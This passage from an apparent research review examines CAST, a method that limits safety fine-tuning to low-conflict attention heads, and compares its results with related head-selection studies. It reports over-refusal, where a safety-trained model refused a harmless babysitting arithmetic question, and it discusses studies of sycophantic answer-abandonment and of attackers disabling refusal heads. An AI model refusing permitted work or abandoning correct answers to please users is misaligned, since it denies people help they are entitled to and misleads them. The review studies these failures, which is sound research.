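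Cai and colleagues say that the combination consistently improves the trade-off, but Mistral is an exception. Training all its heads with PCGrad kept 2 points more capability than the combination did but scored 6 points lower on safety, so neither option was better on both measures.

### Other weights, preference training and a larger model

When Cai and colleagues extended the method to key and value matrices, they combined the scores of all the heads that share a matrix. On Qwen, training only the low-conflict quarter of these matrices gave slightly better capability (68.16 compared with 65.98) and safety (92.59 compared with 91.82) than training all of them. On Llama, training only the low-conflict quarter gave higher capability than training all of them (45.61 compared with 24.37) but lower safety (93.00 compared with 97.11).

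Mistral again differed, since training all the key and value matrices kept more capability than training the low-conflict quarter (32.79 compared with 24.33) but gave much less safety (61.79 compared with 75.29). The Llama results also suggest that the type of matrix can matter more than the choice of heads, since training even a random quarter of the query matrices kept capability at 57.81.

The researchers also tried DPO with preference data from PKU-SafeRLHF. On Llama, training only the low-conflict quarter of heads gave a capability score of 63.44 and a safety score of 85.75, compared with 59.39 and 80.79 for training all heads. On Qwen, the scores were 77.32 and 69.21, compared with 76.81 and 64.74. The Mistral results are unusable because six of the seven test scores are identical to those from the earlier supervised training, apparently through a copying error.

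The largest model was Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each word:

| Heads trained | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.11 | 77.88 |
| All heads | 66.94 | 86.60 |
| High-conflict quarter | 68.60 | 85.48 |
| Low-conflict quarter | 71.67 | 84.85 |

Training only the low-conflict quarter of heads reduced the loss from 6.2 points to 1.4 and kept about 80% of the safety gain. This is encouraging because the method might have worked only on smaller models. But the key and value, DPO and 30B experiments didn't include a run with randomly chosen heads, so they show that CAST can beat training everything, but not how much of the improvement comes from the conflict score.

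### Skipped reasoning steps and refused arithmetic

Much of the lost capability seems to be a change in how the model answers mathematics problems. Training all of Qwen's heads lowered its MMLU score by less than a point and raised its CSQA score slightly. But its scores fell from 91.0% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 26.8% on MATH. The whole drop in the average came from these two tests, which require written working.

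In one GSM8K problem, a lake has 45 frogs, another has 20% fewer, and the task is to find the total. The model with all heads trained answered 66 without showing any steps. The CAST model worked out that the second lake has 36 frogs and correctly answered 81. In another example, the model with all heads trained gave the right answer but again skipped the reasoning, which Cai and colleagues call reasoning collapse.

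The scores suggest that this effect is close to all-or-nothing. Most of the Qwen training runs scored either below 40% or above 70% on GSM8K, depending on the heads and the training method. That would help explain why, in the main table, a random quarter of the heads did far better than three of the four quarters its heads came from. If a small change can decide whether the model shows its working, the average capability of a few runs gives a noisy estimate of how much damage each head causes.

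MMLU is also a poor choice for calibration because its answers are single letters, so neither the gradients nor the accuracy test measures whether the model still writes out its steps. GSM8K does measure this, but calibrating on it gave the misleading ranking on Llama. Adding some worked solutions to the training data might be a simpler remedy, since the 10,000 training examples consisted only of safety-related requests and their harmless counterparts.

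Skipped steps can't explain all of the loss. Llama's MMLU score fell from 59.4% to 46.3% when all heads were trained, even though the test requires only a letter for each answer. The score fell only to 55.7% when the low-conflict quarter of the heads was trained, and to 52.6% with a random quarter.

Some of the wrong answers were refusals. For example, the model with all heads trained apologised and refused to answer a problem about how much someone earned from 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, while the CAST model gave the correct answer, $10. Cai and colleagues conclude that freezing high-conflict heads prevents over-refusal, but they offer only examples like this and report no refusal rates on harmless prompts. The 5,000 harmless training examples may have limited over-refusal in all the models.

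CAST's calibration can't detect the problem either, because its safety prompts are all harmful and its utility questions are ordinary exam questions. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) describes a more suitable test, which uses 30 pairs of requests that differ only in the object, such as how to kill a process and how to kill someone, to find heads that associate the harmless object with refusal. A conflict score could include such pairs, so that training avoids heads that the model needs to tell the two requests apart.

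### Stated limits

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration questions may miss conflicts in specialised areas such as coding and creative writing. They calculate the scores only once, before training, so the conflict could move to other heads as the weights change. Their January 2026 preprint covered only query matrices, which they listed as another limitation. In the later version, they added the key and value experiments and reported that preliminary results for MLPs were consistent, but gave no figures.

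The MLPs contain most of a model's weights, and Zong and colleagues found that the MLPs transferred most of the refusal behaviour between models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also got good results by training only the middle layers' MLPs. CAST selects only among attention heads, which may therefore not be the best part of the network for safety training.

### Chosen and random heads in other experiments

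No other group appears to have published a replication of CAST, but researchers have compared chosen heads with random ones for other purposes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, tried to stop models from abandoning correct answers when a user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output with its output from a similar conversation in which the user agrees, and counted a head as important if this made the model much less likely to apologize. They then trained the 64 most important heads of Llama 2 13B, about 4% of the total, and froze the rest.

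| Training | Correct answers kept | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.89 | 33.89 |
| All weights | 84.06 | 25.32 |
| LoRA | 79.66 | 37.91 |
| 64 chosen heads | 86.72 | 35.48 |
| 64 random heads | 74.05 | not reported |

Choosing the heads helped, but training random heads produced about 81% of the improvement, similar to the proportion in CAST. The random result is the average of five selections, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Cai and colleagues don't report a spread for their random quarters, so it is hard to tell how unusual the low-conflict quarter is. Applying LoRA to the whole network preserved mathematical ability at least as well as training the chosen heads, but changed the targeted behaviour less.

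*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) repeated the method on a model with 576 heads. Switching off 32 chosen heads left 43% of responses sycophantic, compared with 59% for 32 random heads, so the selection found heads that affect sycophancy. Training the chosen heads reduced sycophancy from 24% to 3% in one test, but there was no training run with random heads for comparison.

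The gap was also modest in *LoFiT* (2024), which adds a trained list of numbers to the output of selected heads instead of changing their weights. Across three models and three tests of truthfulness and reasoning, average accuracy was 73.4% when the method chose which 3% of heads to modify, compared with 69.4% for random heads. The best heads differed between tasks, and using heads chosen for another task lowered accuracy on a truthfulness test by as much as 10 points, sometimes below the result for random heads. CAST's poor result with GSM8K calibration fits this pattern, since a ranking of heads based on one kind of question may not suit another.

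The most recent comparison, *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and instruction following. It ranked heads by the length of the gradient, which CAST's cosine leaves out, and trained the top half. Training the top half beat training the bottom half on every test. It also beat training a random half in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to 15 points, but the random half was ahead by up to 2.5 points in the other three.

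They also trained a model on one task and then another, using mostly different heads for each. This usually reduced forgetting while still letting the model learn the new task. Their theory explains which heads to use. If g_old and g_new are the gradients of the old and new tasks in the heads that training changes, the old task's loss can change no faster than

‖g_old‖ × ‖g_new‖

For safety training, this would mean choosing heads where the capability gradient is short, so that training can do little damage, and the safety gradient is long, so that the model still learns to refuse. This rule is more cautious than CAST's because it also avoids heads where both gradients are long but point in similar directions. Shi, Yang and colleagues found that rankings calculated before training remained useful for hundreds of steps, which gives some support for calculating scores only once. Their experiments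 didn't involve safety, though, and a gradient's length could stay stable while its direction changes.

### Spreading safety training across all heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, took the opposite approach and tried to make refusals depend on many heads, so that an attacker couldn't prevent refusals by interfering with a few. While training on harmful prompts, they switched off each head at random half the time, so the model had to learn to refuse using the remaining heads. They mixed in ordinary instructions with no heads switched off, and gave these four times as much weight as the harmful prompts.

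The four models lost little capability. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the largest drop was 2.5 points, and Llama 3's GSM8K score didn't change. Refusals of the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench rose by 2 points in Llama 2 and fell slightly in the other three models.

So training safety into heads throughout the network doesn't have to cause the losses that Cai and colleagues measured. The comparison isn't direct, because all four models had already had safety training and learned from only 256 harmful prompts. The models also trained on their own responses, which may have disrupted them less, as in the experiments where Xie and colleagues had a model rewrite its safety data. A fair comparison would use a model's own responses to train all heads, a random quarter of them or a low-conflict quarter, and adjust the amount of training until the three resulting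 models were equally safe.
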